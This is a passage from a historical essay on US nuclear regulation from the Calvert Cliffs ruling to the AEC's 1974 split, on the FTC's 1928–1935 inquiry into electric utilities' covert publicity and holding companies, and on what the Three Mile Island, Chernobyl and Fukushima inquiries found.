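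The AEC would not judge waste heat and similar effects for itself. If a company met the standards of other federal or state agencies, the AEC would accept that, and a licensing board would consider the question only if somebody raised it. Nobody could raise it in a case whose hearing the AEC had announced before 4 March 1971, fourteen months after the National Environmental Policy Act took effect. The AEC also refused to suspend construction of plants, or to order changes to them for environmental reasons, before a full review. After their lawyers warned that a court would probably reject an earlier draft of these rules, the commissioners had broadened it, but only slightly, because they feared delays in licensing above all.

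Baltimore Gas and Electric was then building two 880-megawatt reactors at Calvert Cliffs, on Chesapeake Bay in Maryland. Scientists from Johns Hopkins University had opposed the construction permits in 1969, arguing that tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen, would build up in seafood, but they did not convince the licensing board. The Calvert Cliffs Coordinating Committee, a local coalition, then joined the National Wildlife Federation and the Sierra Club in hiring Anthony Roisman, a 32-year-old lawyer with little experience of environmental cases. He advised them to petition the AEC first, because a full suit could be very expensive. When the AEC turned the petition down, they went to the federal appeals court in Washington.

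On 23 July 1971 the D.C. Circuit ruled for the petitioners in *Calvert Cliffs' Coordinating Committee, Inc. v. United States Atomic Energy Commission*. Judge J. Skelly Wright held that courts could make agencies follow the procedures in the National Environmental Policy Act, and wrote that the AEC's "crabbed interpretation" made "a mockery" of the law. The AEC could not wait "like an umpire" for others to bring complaints. It had to weigh each plant's benefits against its environmental costs, even where another agency had certified that the plant met its standards. Wright called the fourteen-month gap "shocking" and, in the Federal Reporter text of the opinion, said the AEC's slowness in writing its rules did not "indicate overenthusiasm".

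The AEC's lawyers did not mention cheap power in its defence, but argued that the country faced a shortage of electricity and could not risk delay. Wright answered that the threat of a power crisis "must not be used to create a blackout of environmental consideration". Promises of abundance may have helped get the reactors ordered, but by 1971 the AEC was justifying its hurry by the fear of a shortage.

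James Schlesinger, who replaced Seaborg that summer, chose not to appeal. Within six weeks of the ruling the AEC had rewritten its rules. Its staff now had to make their own assessment of every plant's environmental effects, including waste heat, and of its costs and benefits, and to advise the licensing board on whether to grant the permit. Companies with plants under construction had to show why work should not stop in the meantime. Harold Price, still the head of regulation, told the commissioners that the ruling affected eighty-three reactors. He hoped to hold the delays to six months if he could hire sixty more specialists, while others expected as much as a year. The new rules still excused companies from discussing the most severe of the AEC's nine classes of accident, which the agency considered too improbable.

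The plaintiffs won a ruling that required the AEC to consider whether each plant would harm the environment, early enough for the findings to affect its decisions. The judges did not find that the reactors would harm the bay. A commission appointed by Maryland's governor had concluded in 1969 that they would not seriously harm it, and both reactors eventually opened. The Environmental Law Reporter's *Landmark decision on the National Environmental Policy Act* (1971) described the ruling as notice to all other federal agencies.

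### Would the emergency cooling work?

A reactor keeps producing heat after it shuts down, because radioactive material in its fuel continues to decay, and water has to carry that heat away. If the largest pipe broke, the water would rush out and the fuel would heat up fast. An emergency system would then pump in fresh water, but that water might not reach the fuel before the zirconium tubes around it became brittle and shattered. Water could not flow properly through a collapsed core, so the fuel might melt. With small reactors, designers had counted on the containment building to hold in the radioactivity even then. By 1966 the AEC's experts had realised that molten fuel in a large reactor might breach the building, so public safety depended on the emergency cooling.

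Nobody had tried such a system in a working reactor. The AEC originally planned to test one at a test reactor in Idaho in 1971, but by 1970 it did not expect the tests before late 1974. Walker blames the delay on poor management by the contractor, a redesign halfway through, strict quality standards and tight budgets during the Vietnam War.

The promise of abundance also helps explain the state of the research. The AEC wanted to develop fast breeders, the type it had licensed at Lagoona Beach, and told the government's budget office that they would provide "a virtually unlimited supply of low cost energy". Milton Shaw, who ran reactor development, did not get all the money he requested, and he gave a growing share of the safety budget to the breeder while cutting research on the water-cooled reactors that companies were building. Spending on water-reactor research fell from more than $30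 million a year in the mid-1960s to about $23 million. The breeder's share was small, at $7 million in 1970, and lack of money may not have been the main cause of the delay in Idaho, though it stopped other experiments. Still, this is better evidence that a promise weakened safety work than anything in the record of the 1950s, because the officials who made the promise also divided up the research money and gave the breeder priority.

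In November and December 1970 researchers in Idaho ran four small tests with an electrically heated model core nine inches long, compared with twelve feet for a real core. When they let the cooling water escape through a break and injected the emergency supply, about 90 per cent of that supply flowed out through the same break without reaching the core. The model was a poor copy of a power reactor because it had a single cooling loop, while commercial plants had two to four, which gave the water other ways to the core. But the engineers were worried because their calculations had not predicted the result. Tests at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee then showed that the fuel tubes could turn brittle after two minutes at 2,500 degrees Fahrenheit, below the manufacturers' safe limit of 2,700.

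The AEC tried to keep the matter to itself, as it had with the accident study it had withheld since 1965. It had a legal duty to inform the Joint Committee but did not do so until two members heard about the tests on a visit to Idaho. The *Washington Post* put the story on its front page on 26 May 1971. Three weeks later the AEC issued temporary rules, called the interim criteria, before its own task force had finished studying the problem. Their main requirement was that the tubes not exceed 2,300 degrees in an accident.

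The Union of Concerned Scientists, a group founded in 1969 to oppose the misuse of technology in the Vietnam War and the arms race, replied in July that the emergency systems were "likely to fail". It then wrote a critique of the interim criteria, and intervenors began to use its work in licensing cases. At one hearing, Roisman brought in Daniel Ford, who co-wrote the critique, to help him question witnesses, according to the transcript in the files of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). In December 1971 the board considering the Indian Point II reactor, north of New York City, announced that it lacked enough information about emergency cooling to grant a licence.

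The AEC had by then decided to settle the issue in a single national hearing. According to the findings in *Nader v. Ray*, a later suit by the consumer advocate Ralph Nader, its stated purpose was to help the commissioners decide whether to keep or change the interim criteria. The hearing opened on 27 January 1972, and its sessions took up about six months between then and July 1973. Ford and Kendall (1974) describe the AEC's regulatory staff, the four reactor manufacturers and eighteen utilities on one side, opposed by sixty citizens' groups that had combined as the Consolidated National Intervenors, with the Union of Concerned Scientists as their technical advisers. AEC employees sat as the hearing board. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, the AEC's outside safety advisers, preferred to stay out of the hearing. In a letter to Schlesinger, *ACRS Participation in Rule-Making Hearing*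 (1972), the committee insisted that the public should receive its advice only in written reports on which its members had reached a consensus, which would have kept any disagreement among them off the record.

The intervenors had no laboratory, so they built their case from the AEC's own documents and from questions to its own engineers, many of whom had doubts. In 1971 William Cottrell, who directed nuclear safety research at Oak Ridge, privately told the AEC that his staff questioned whether the 2,300-degree limit would keep the tubes from becoming brittle, and wrote of "the wide gaps in our knowledge". Morris Rosen and Robert Colmar, of the AEC's regulatory staff, advised the task force that the computer calculations did not give enough assurance to be a basis for licensing. Under questioning, the engineers repeated such doubts in public, which made them harder for the AEC to dismiss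 than criticism from its opponents. Philip Rittenhouse of Oak Ridge also named colleagues who shared his doubts.

The final rule, issued in December 1973, lowered the temperature limit to 2,200 degrees, limited steam corrosion to 17 per cent of any tube's thickness, and prescribed cautious assumptions for the calculations. The critics had wanted much more. Nader asked the AEC to shut down twenty plants or lower their power limits, and the appeals court in Washington upheld its refusal, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's *Nader v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1975). The intervenors were right that the AEC was licensing reactors with less knowledge than it had admitted. They did not show that the cooling systems would fail, and Walker notes that the open questions turned out to be resolvable, given time and money.

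### The split of 1974

On 11 October 1974 President Ford signed the Energy Reorganization Act, which abolished the AEC. Its laboratories and most of its technical staff went to a new Energy Research and Development Administration. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over licensing and safety, with no duty to promote the industry. Both agencies began work on 19 January 1975, according to *Atomic Fission*, a history of the Act (Wellock and Boyle, 2025). The NRC also gained its own research office. The AEC's regulators had depended on Shaw's division for safety tests and complained that it ignored their requests and did not always tell them what projects cost or when they would finish.

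The official papers on the split of the AEC give more prominence to energy research than to nuclear regulation. The Senate's report on the bill, in the collection of the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library, lists the bill's first purpose as consolidating the government's "fragmented and uncoordinated" energy research, and its second as better regulation of nuclear power. *Enrolled Bill H.R. 11510* (1974), a White House staff memo to Ford, names the sponsor as Chet Holifield, who had called the breeder "indispensable" and was no critic of the industry. The order of events would also fit a split caused by what the lawsuits and hearings had exposed, and the public embarrassment was still fresh. An engineer in the Idaho programme had resigned that September with accusations against the AEC, and the *New York Times* had printed his letter on its front page.

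The oil embargo of October 1973 made energy research urgent, but the plan to split the Atomic Energy Commission came earlier. President Nixon was preparing a large reorganisation of the government in the spring of 1971, before the Calvert Cliffs ruling, and Walker reports that he backed the breeder partly to win Holifield's support for the reorganisation. In June 1973 Nixon proposed a separate energy research agency and a commission that would only regulate. Utilities in several regions had by then been short of generating capacity for a few years, so worry about energy supply also began well before the embargo.

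The split was easy for administrative reasons. Price's staff had reported directly to the commissioners since 1961 and had worked in a separate building since 1963. By the 1970s the shortage of specialists was a much weaker argument against two agencies than it had been in 1954. An agency responsible for research on coal and solar power as well as reactors was also an odd place to license nuclear plants. These reasons don't explain the timing, because people had been pointing out the AEC's conflict of interest since the 1950s and Congress could have acted on it at any time in the previous decade.

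Energy policy probably decided when the AEC ended and what happened to its laboratories. Exposure better explains why the regulators did not move with the laboratories. By 1973 the AEC's critics had little trust in its safety assurances, and an agency with a larger budget and a broader duty to produce energy would have had even more trouble convincing them. This explanation is inferred from the circumstances and has weaker support than the one for timing. Eric Boyle, one of the Act's two historians, spoke of "various factors" when the Department of Energy (2025) announced the book.

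### The end of the joint committee

The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy lasted less than three years after the AEC ended. Observers have described it as one of the most powerful committees in the history of Congress, according to the Congressional Research Service's *9/11 Commission Recommendations*. On 4 January 1977 the House took away its power over legislation (U.S. House of Representatives, *Joint Committees*, 2017). *Public Law 95-110*, of 20 September 1977, abolished the committee and reassigned its functions.

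Baumgartner and Jones's theory predicts roughly this sequence, in which outsiders first gain ground in the courts and the old committee later loses its exclusive claim. The Calvert Cliffs case fits especially well because the plaintiffs relied on a law outside the Joint Committee's jurisdiction. In December 1970 Representative John Dingell, who was not on the committee, was already questioning the AEC about its compliance with that law.

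The committee's end has simpler explanations, though. The one agency it oversaw no longer existed, and that agency's successors also dealt with coal, oil and solar power, which were other committees' responsibility. Holifield had retired by the start of 1975, and Senator John Pastore, its other long-serving leader, left at the end of 1976, days before the House acted. Losing either the agency or these leaders would have weakened the committee even without a dispute over reactor safety.

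## The Federal Trade Commission's inquiry into electric utility publicity, 1928 to 1935

In 1928 the Senate ordered the Federal Trade Commission to investigate the private electric companies' publicity campaign, which came a generation before the AEC's. The commission spent seven years examining the companies' papers and questioning their staff, so the campaign's files became public in a more orderly way than the AEC's private doubts. Historians learned about those doubts piecemeal, when a commissioner fell out with his colleagues, an engineer spoke frankly under questioning or somebody threatened to sue.

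On 15 February 1928, the Senate ordered the Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair methods of competition, to investigate electric utility companies. Most of the order, printed in the commission's annual report (Federal Trade Commission, 1929), concerned money, such as how the companies sold their shares and what holding companies charged the utilities they controlled. But the Senate also wanted to know whether the companies had tried to influence opinion about public ownership of electricity by spending money or "through the control of the avenues of publicity". It required open hearings and a transcript every thirty days.

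Two complaints led to the order. William Ripley, a Harvard economist, had criticised the finances of the holding companies, and Senator Thomas Walsh of Montana took up his case. Senator George Norris of Nebraska was angry about Samuel Insull, the Chicago utility owner, who had given more than $100,000 to the Senate campaign of Frank Smith, the head of the Illinois commission that regulated Insull's companies. The Senate refused to seat Smith. According to the Foundation for American Innovation, Norris turned to Insull's business affairs after an investigation of Insull's election spending came to nothing.

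The utilities opposed Walsh's plan for a special Senate committee, and the Senate gave the inquiry to the Federal Trade Commission instead. According to the commission's own history of the hearings, several progressive senators doubted that it was up to the job, but it surprised them.

### The association's publicity

The National Electric Light Association was the trade body of the private electric companies. It had more than 500 member companies, which produced over 90 per cent of the country's electricity, according to DeSmog (2023), an advocacy news site reporting on a book by the historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway. In the 1920s the association's main political aim was to stop cities, states and the federal government from owning power plants. Both sides accepted that a town needed only one set of wires, so competition could not keep prices down. Supporters of public ownership said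 a city would charge less because it needed no profit, while opponents said politicians would run the plants badly and give the jobs to their friends.

The association's leaders promised that private companies would make power cheaper and more plentiful. According to Utah Digital Newspapers' *Electric Drive for Steam and Interlinked Power Plants Are Held Saving*, the association's executive manager, Merlin Aylesworth, told a convention in Pasadena that more efficient production was the only answer to the high cost of living. Delegates also heard plans to link all the country's power companies. In January 1928 Samuel Insull's brother Martin told a public relations conference in Maine that the industry wanted only a fair living and the satisfaction of "making two blades of grass grow where one grew before" (Utah Digital Newspapers' *Just a Fair Living*, 1928). By the Depression one of the Insulls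 was arguing in the trade magazine Public Utilities Fortnightly that the average household paid less than 8½ cents a day for power, the price of a cigar, and that the politicians' fuss was absurd.

These promises were more modest than Strauss's, and household rates did fall during the 1920s. The companies also had a commercial reason to lower rates. Matthew Sloan, the head of New York Edison, told the 1929 convention that customers always used more current after a rate cut (Time's *Less Cost & Propaganda*). The doubtful part of the promise was the claim that only private ownership could deliver cheap power.

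The association and its state bureaus usually hid their part in making that case. David Nye's *Public Relations as Covert Political Communication* reconstructs the method from the trade commission's volumes. The New York office wrote a story in general terms. A local bureau added the names of nearby companies and citizens and sent it to newspapers, whose editors printed it free as news, often without knowing where it came from. The bureaus also wrote editorials, and letters for prominent local people to sign. Newspapers printed the equivalent of 156 pages of this material in New England in 1923, and 334 pages in Missouri. More than a tenth of it was editorials and letters.

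Any one reader saw less of this material than the totals suggest. In Louisiana and Mississippi, fifty-two newspapers carried more than 4,500 column inches in a year, an average of less than two inches a week for each paper. The disguise probably mattered more than the volume, because a reader who would skip a power company's advertisement might trust a neighbour's letter.

The bureaus also targeted schools. Thomas O'Connor reported in *Harvard Professor Heads Meetings of Professors and Utility Men* that the New England bureau sent its literature to 289 schools in one year under the slogan "For use of school students, English, current topics, and debating classes". The association encouraged publishers to rewrite some textbooks, campaigned to remove others from the curriculum, endowed scholarships and paid for research. Charles Ripley, a General Electric publicist, gave a lecture called "The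 Romance of Power" more than a hundred times in four months. His slides showed the drudgery of people in Europe and Asia who did not have American electricity.

In 1926 E. A. Stewart, an agricultural engineer at the University of Minnesota, published a booklet on Ontario, whose provincial government ran the largest public power system in North America. He concluded that there was no "miracle of cheap electricity" on Ontario's farms. The booklet went to every member of Congress. It did not mention that the association had sponsored the research and paid for the printing and postage, so readers could not have known to question Stewart's figures. Nye reports that Ontario farmers paid about 40 per cent of what American farmers did for electricity, but that figure comes from Judson King, who campaigned for public power, and a fair comparison would have to allow for Ontario's subsidies to rural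 lines.

In a second case, the companies' allies used sponsored research directly against an investigation. The association had paid the Harvard Business School to study how much electricity crossed state lines. In January 1928 the president of the Investment Bankers Association told senators that Walsh's committee had no interstate problem to investigate, because the study put the share at only 9.06 per cent. O'Connor, who had advised the supporters of a similar inquiry in Massachusetts, pointed out that the study covered a single year and left out the rising trend. The study's foreword disclosed the association's payment.

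The association's yearly publicity budget rose from about $500,000 in 1923 to more than $1 million in 1928. Its members spent far more. The commission found that local utilities put about 1.5 per cent of their gross revenue into public relations and advertising, over $25 million in 1927, though this must include ordinary advertisements for irons and lamps. For a household paying 8½ cents a day, 1.5 per cent is about 47 cents a year. The title of Ernest Gruening's *The Public Pays* (1931) refers to this cost. The book summarizes the first three years of hearings, but Gruening was not neutral, having edited a Maine newspaper that fought Insull's interests there. Whether customers or shareholders bore the cost depended on how utilities recorded it in their accounts. Decades later, in a case that Midpage reproduces, power companies were still arguing that advertising against public power was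 an ordinary operating expense.

### Holding companies and state regulators

A holding company produces nothing and exists to own enough voting shares in other companies to control them. Suppose a power company has plant worth $100 million, financed with $50 million in bonds, $25 million in preferred shares without votes and $25 million in ordinary voting shares. Half of the voting shares, worth $12.5 million, are enough to control the company. If a holding company owns only those shares and raised its own money in the same proportions, an investor can control both companies with about $1.6 million. Adding a second holding company on top reduces that to about $200,000.

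Losses multiply in the same way. If the plant loses a sixteenth of its value, $6.25 million, the power company's ordinary shares lose a quarter of theirs. The holding company's block of those shares is now worth about $9.4 million, just enough to cover its own bonds and preferred shares, so its ordinary shareholders have nothing left, although the power company is still solvent and operating.

State commissions let the power company at the bottom charge rates that covered its costs and gave a fair return on its capital, so higher costs generally meant higher rates. The holding company could exploit this by selling management, engineering and construction to the companies it controlled. In its final report, the Federal Trade Commission found that the profits on such services had in some instances ranged from 50 to over 300 per cent of their cost. A power company could therefore pay more than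 $400 for a service that cost $100 to provide. The commission wrote that contracts of this kind often left "only a hollow corporate shell" for the state to regulate, because a holding company that was usually unregulated made the real decisions.

In 1944 a speaker from the Securities and Exchange Commission (the SEC), which by then enforced the law against holding companies, said the companies had served the public where they joined neighbouring plants into strong regional systems. During the boom, though, they competed to buy companies across the country and abroad, with little regard for engineering. The trade commission judged that they had so far done the public more harm than good.

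The industry had helped to choose regulation by state commissions. A critical history of Insull in the libertarian magazine Reason (1986) argues that he and his allies used publicity to make the public dissatisfied with competition, so that states would grant utilities protected monopolies. This is close to Stigler's account of regulation as something an industry acquires. The history is one-sided, since many reformers also wanted state commissions and thought duplicate wires wasteful, but it suggests that the companies were not simply resisting oversight. They preferred state regulation to public ownership, and state regulators could not examine the holding companies.

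### The Insull collapse

Insull had come from England in 1881 to be Thomas Edison's secretary, and by the late 1920s his group supplied power in many states. Middle West Utilities, his main holding company, controlled smaller holding companies such as Central & South West Utilities, which controlled power companies in Texas and Oklahoma. Two investment companies in Chicago held shares in the group and helped his family keep control of it.

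In 1930 Insull bought out a rival, Cyrus Eaton, who had been accumulating shares in the group, borrowing much of the money from banks with shares as security. Share prices kept falling, the banks asked for more security, and by early 1932 he had none left to give. That April, Middle West Utilities and the two investment companies went into receivership, under outside managers appointed by a court. Many small shareholders lost their savings. Insull left for Europe, and after the government brought him back in 1934 a Chicago jury acquitted him of fraud. His main operating companies in Chicago survived, as would be expected in a pyramid, where losses fall hardest on the holding companies at the top.

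### The 1935 Act and the telegrams

A clause in President Roosevelt's bill to regulate holding companies would let the government abolish the largest of them. Opponents called it the "death sentence". The Senate passed the bill in June 1935, and the utilities then concentrated on the House. Congress received thousands of telegrams against the clause.

Senator Hugo Black of Alabama, a former prosecutor, led a committee to investigate the lobbying. In July the manager of a telegraph office in Warren, Pennsylvania, testified that a utility's representative had written 1,300 telegrams, signed them with names from the city directory and paid to send them (Papers Past's *Bogus Telegrams*). Time identified the representative's employer as Associated Gas & Electric and reported similar testimony from York, Pennsylvania. According to the encyclopaedia article *Public Utilities Holding Company Act*,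 the committee found that more than 14,000 telegrams had come from eleven places, and that the companies' lobbyists had paid for nearly all of them and signed people's names without asking. Some of the opposition may have been genuine, since holding companies had many real shareholders, and those who had lost money in 1932 had reason to fear another loss.

The exposure came too late for the first House vote, as the House had softened the clause by 2 July, two weeks before the Warren testimony. The compromise Roosevelt signed on 26 August generally limited each holding company to an integrated power system, a looser test than the Senate's, and put the SEC in charge. The SEC needed about twenty-five years of legal action to break up the big groups. Black's inquiry also led to the first federal law requiring lobbyists to disclose their spending and aims.

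Covert campaigning may have continued anyway. A 1937 letter to Norris, published by the SEC Historical Society (1937), alleged that private utilities were secretly using a Milwaukee advertising firm to fight city power plants across the country. Congress repealed the 1935 Act in 2005, and the Center for Biological Diversity (2022) has since petitioned the Federal Trade Commission for a new inquiry into electric utilities.

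### Exposure, Depression or losses

Exposure of the publicity campaign did not produce a federal law by itself. In May 1928, two months into the hearings, President Coolidge told reporters that the facts so far seemed to be mostly matters for the states (Coolidge Foundation's *Press Conference, May 18, 1928* (1928)). The commission had nearly finished with the associations' publicity by June 1929, six years before the holding company law.

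The exposure changed behaviour outside Congress. The New England bureau dropped its slogan, and the National Education Association, the main teachers' organisation, appointed a committee on utility propaganda, whose chairman said that schools should teach children "how to think, not what to think" (Time's *Indoctrination of Youth*). After witnesses revealed that utility interests owned large stakes in newspapers, Ira Copley, who published twenty-three papers, travelled to Washington to volunteer a statement (Time's *Power & the Press, cont*). The National Electric Light Association dissolved in February 1933, and the Edison Electric Institute replaced it. Insull's utility empire had already collapsed by then, so the hearings were not the only cause.

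Investors' losses probably did the most to bring about the 1935 Act. The Depression gave Roosevelt a Congress willing to regulate business, but the Insull collapse gave legislators a particular reason to single out holding companies. The inquiry's financial half then explained how the losses had happened. Time's *Power Probe* had already called that half the more politically explosive because it affected the public's money. The Act closely followed the subject of the financial findings but not the commission's preferred methods, which were to tax holding companies first and prohibit abuses second. The commission claimed only that its reports were "among the influences" behind this and other laws. Nobody can completely separate the Depression's effect from that of the losses, because falling share prices brought Insull down.

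The campaign may have delayed all this by helping to keep regulation with the states, where it was weakest. The Harvard study shows the industry's allies trying to do that. But they failed to stop the inquiry, and Coolidge had his own reasons for thinking that electricity was a matter for the states.

### What the subpoenas reached

In 1926 anyone could read Stewart's booklet or a citizen's letter in a Missouri newspaper, but only the sponsors' files connected the booklet to the association's money and the letter to a publicity office. A company that opens its archive voluntarily has little reason to include such papers, and historians working only from published material would probably have counted the letters as public opinion. By the summer of 1929 the commission had examined 148 witnesses and collected 4,489 exhibits. It also had budgets, which are by far the best evidence that a campaign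 was coordinated.

The Federal Trade Commission had limited power to demand companies' papers. According to its 1934 report, most of the publicity evidence came from industry associations and their state committees. Electric Bond & Share, one of the largest holding companies, refused to hand over its expense ledgers, and the dispute delayed the publicity hearings for about three months. In July 1929 a federal judge ruled that the company's officers had to testify, but that the commission had not yet shown enough reason to see the books. The commission asked Congress for clearer powers.

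The Senate had asked the investigators about publicity on public ownership, so their volumes contain much more on that than on the industry's promises about prices. Nye notes that General Electric's name rarely appears in the index, although its chairman sat on the association's publication committee and its president helped to distribute pamphlets.

Black's committee went much further than the trade commission and was sued for it. *New Deal Mass Surveillance* (Beito, 2018) describes how it used tax returns, sweeping subpoenas and copies of millions of telegrams, and widened its investigation from the utilities to opponents of Roosevelt's programme in general. It demanded every telegram that a Chicago law firm had sent or received over ten months (Time's *Black Booty*). The firm's senior partner, a Republican critic of Roosevelt, sued, and a judge barred the telegraph company from complying.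 The newspaper publisher William Randolph Hearst also sued, relying on a law that forbade telegraph companies to disclose private messages (vLex's *Hearst v. Black*). The appeals court considered the mass search unlawful but held that it could not order a Senate committee to return the telegrams.

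## What disaster inquiries found in the United States, the Soviet Union and Japan

Reactor accidents in 1979, 1986 and 2011 gave investigators access to the kind of internal papers that the Federal Trade Commission had struggled to get from the utilities. A presidential commission investigated the American accident, a group of international safety experts reviewed the Soviet one, and the Japanese parliament appointed its own commission. All three inquiries set out to explain why a reactor had failed. They discussed publicity only where engineers, regulators or managers had come to believe it, so they provide little evidence about abundance campaigns, but they found that evidence without looking for it.

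### Three Mile Island

By the 1970s the American nuclear industry was promising safety at least as often as cheap power. Its favourite evidence was the Reactor Safety Study, published by the NRC in 1975. The AEC had commissioned it from a team under Norman Rasmussen, an MIT engineer. The summary compared reactor accidents with meteorite strikes and put an American's yearly chance of dying in a reactor accident at one in 5 billion, assuming 100 reactors were running. In January 1979 the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the summary because outside reviewers had found that it did not convey how uncertain the figures were.

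On 28 March 1979 the pumps that fed water to the steam generators stopped at Unit 2 of the Three Mile Island plant, near Harrisburg, Pennsylvania. A relief valve opened to lower the pressure in the reactor and then stuck open, and cooling water poured out. The emergency cooling that the intervenors of 1972 had doubted came on automatically and worked, but the operators misread their instruments, thought the system held too much water, and cut the flow. About half the core melted, though very little radioactivity escaped.

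President Carter appointed a twelve-member commission to investigate the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, chaired by John Kemeny, a mathematician and the president of Dartmouth College. The commission reported in October that, after years with no visible harm to the public, the belief that nuclear plants were safe enough "grew into a conviction", and that this explained why people had not taken steps that could have prevented the accident. Advertising may have strengthened the conviction, but the commission attributed it to the plants' operating record.

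Congress had ended the AEC's dual mandate in 1974, so the Kemeny Commission was also judging whether that reform had worked. It found that some of the "old promotional philosophy" still influenced the NRC, which had sometimes put the industry's convenience ahead of safety. That looks more like Kwak's cultural capture than Stigler's bargain of votes and money, because the staff who had licensed reactors for the AEC kept the same outlook when they licensed them for the NRC.

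The commission thought the rules had become so long and complicated that companies and regulators attended to compliance and lost sight of safety. The NRC had concentrated on the sudden break of the largest pipe, the subject of the 1972 hearing, although the Reactor Safety Study had pointed out that smaller leaks combined with human error were much more likely. The commission noted that, by the study's own probabilities, an accident like this one should have been expected within the 400 or so reactor-years that American plants had already run. Speakers had quoted other parts of the study to reassure people.

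A more direct warning came in September 1977, when the same kind of valve stuck open at Davis-Besse, an Ohio plant from the same manufacturer, Babcock & Wilcox, and the operators there also cut the emergency cooling too soon. The reactor was at 9 per cent of full power and they found the valve in about twenty minutes, so the fuel survived. In February 1978 Bert Dunn, a Babcock & Wilcox engineer, wrote to colleagues that at full power the fuel might well have been damaged, and asked the company to send its customers new instructions. It sent none before the accident. James Creswell, an NRC inspector worried about Davis-Besse, spent months trying to interest his superiors and finally reached two of the commissioners six days before the accident. The warnings stalled in offices that each thought somebody else was handling them. As far as the commission could tell, nobody in either organisation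 was protecting the industry's image.

The Kemeny Commission wanted a single administrator to replace the NRC's five commissioners, and an office that would take part in licensing hearings without first negotiating with the applicant. Such negotiations had left the hearings of the 1960s with little substance. Carter kept the five commissioners and gave their chairman more authority. The NRC ordered better control rooms and operator training, and the companies set up an institute to inspect one another's plants. In his later history, *Three Mile Island*, Walker calls the accident the most important event in the first fifty years of American nuclear regulation. Nader, in *Assesment of J. Kemeny’s Report from Pres. Commission on Accident at TMI*, thought the commission's members had worded their report carefully to avoid clear answers, and took the industry's relief as a sign of this.

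### Chernobyl

In June 1954 the Soviet Union became the first country to connect a nuclear reactor to the electricity grid, with a small plant at Obninsk, near Moscow. The "peaceful atom" became a standard theme of Soviet publicity, which contrasted it with the American bomb. Igor Kurchatov, who had led the Soviet bomb project, described a large programme of nuclear power stations to the 1956 Communist Party congress. In Pripyat, the town built for workers at the Chernobyl plant in Ukraine, a building carried the slogan "Let the atom be a worker, not a soldier". In February 1986 *Soviet Life*, a government magazine for American readers, ran a feature on the town in which Vitaly Sklyarov, Ukraine's power minister, put the odds of a meltdown at one in 10,000 years.

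A Soviet decree of September 1966 called for 11.9 gigawatts of nuclear capacity by 1977, 8 of them from the RBMK, a new type of reactor that uses graphite to slow neutrons and boiling water to carry off heat. Planners compared three reactor types for Chernobyl and found that the RBMK had the worst engineering and economic prospects. In 1968 two ministries chose a gas-cooled design, but nine months later they switched to the RBMK because its equipment was easier to get. These details come from a 1991 report by a Soviet commission that Nikolai Shteynberg chaired for the state's safety regulator. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which grew out of Eisenhower's proposal to the United Nations, published the report in 1992 as an annex to *The Chernobyl Accident*, known as INSAG-7.

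The RBMK reactor had two faults that made each other worse. Water absorbs some neutrons, so when it boiled away, more neutrons were left to split the fuel. The graphite kept slowing them, so the power rose and the extra heat boiled more water. This effect was small with fresh fuel and grew as the fuel aged. The other fault was in the control rods, which operators lower into the core to absorb neutrons and stop the reaction. Below each rod hung a length of graphite, and when the rod was fully raised, a 1.25-metre column of water sat under the graphite. As the rod came down, the graphite pushed that water out of the bottom of the core. Graphite absorbs fewer neutrons than water, so an emergency shutdown could speed the reaction up for the first few seconds. A rod took eighteen seconds to go all the way in.

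On the night of 26 April 1986, the staff of Chernobyl's Unit 4 were testing whether a turbine could power the pumps while it slowed down. They had raised nearly all the control rods to keep the reactor's power from falling. Then somebody pressed the emergency shutdown button. INSAG thought it likely that the descending rods triggered the explosion in an already dangerous reactor.

Physicists had measured the rod effect in late 1983, during the start-up of Ignalina in Lithuania and of Chernobyl Unit 4. That December the Kurchatov Institute, which was in scientific charge of the reactor, wrote that a closer analysis would probably reveal other dangerous situations. In February 1984 the chief designer told the plants that he intended to let operators fully raise no more than 150 of the 211 rods. He never imposed the limit, and according to INSAG's main text, "apparently the matter was forgotten".

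An accident at the Leningrad plant in November 1975 had already exposed the first fault. Officials blamed a defective fuel channel, but a commission at the ministry that designed the reactors recognized that the design was at fault. It recommended a faster shutdown system, which nobody built until after 1986. The staff at Chernobyl never learned what had caused the Leningrad accident.

Some of these faults came from decisions to get more electricity out of the reactor. The designers accepted the strong effect of boiling because they wanted to leave fuel in the core for longer, which was cheaper. In their technical documents, they also rejected the usual practice of dropping all the rods at once in an emergency. They argued that the grid relied on so few large stations that it could not withstand the sudden loss of one, so the system should lower the power in a controlled way wherever it could.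 The Shteynberg commission objected that they had designed the emergency system to suit the power supply instead of nuclear safety. It also blamed bonuses and penalties that led operators to put output ahead of caution. This is the closest that any of the inquiries came to connecting plentiful electricity with a particular dangerous part. However, the pressure came from production plans, which would have existed without the slogans painted in Pripyat.

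Shteynberg's commission made one finding about the promises themselves, that senior designers "kept asserting that the RBMK reactor was extremely safe" and the staff became complacent. The assurances therefore misled the operators as well as the public. The operators knew they had to keep a minimum number of rods in the core, but they thought the rule was there to keep the power evenly spread. Nobody had told them that the shutdown system depended on it. The computer that calculated the number of rods was fifty metres from the control desk and took ten to fifteen minutes.

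Until 1984, the body that supervised Soviet nuclear safety was a division of the ministry that designed the reactors and made the country's nuclear weapons. The rules required designers to list every departure from the safety standards. The safety report for Chernobyl Units 3 and 4 listed none, and three supervisory bodies approved the report in 1975. The Shteynberg commission later found breaches of nine articles of the nuclear safety regulations. Specialists within the system wrote warnings, but no court, local group or newspaper could use them.

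After the accident the ministries added absorbers to the cores, lengthened the rods and introduced richer fuel. They cut the rods' insertion time to twelve seconds and added a separate set of rods that acts in under two and a half seconds. The Shteynberg commission concluded that the designers must have known what was wrong, because they announced the main measures within a month and a half. Legal reform was much slower. In 1991 the country still had no law on nuclear power, and the regulator lacked money, staff and a legal basis.

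### Fukushima

Japan's campaign had American help. In January 1954 Matsutaro Shoriki's newspaper, the *Yomiuri Shimbun*, ran a series on atomic energy under a title meaning that people had at last caught the sun. That March, fallout from an American bomb test in the Pacific sickened the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon*. One of the men died, and a petition against nuclear weapons gathered more than thirty million signatures. American officials wanted to calm this anger, and in November 1955 their information service and Shoriki's newspaper opened an exhibition on the peaceful atom in Tokyo. It drew about 360,000 people in six weeks, then toured the country. In 1956 it was held in the Hiroshima museum that commemorates the bombing. The media historian Tetsuo Arima has since found files showing that the Central Intelligence Agency dealt with Shoriki, who became the first chairman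 of Japan's Atomic Energy Commission in January 1956.

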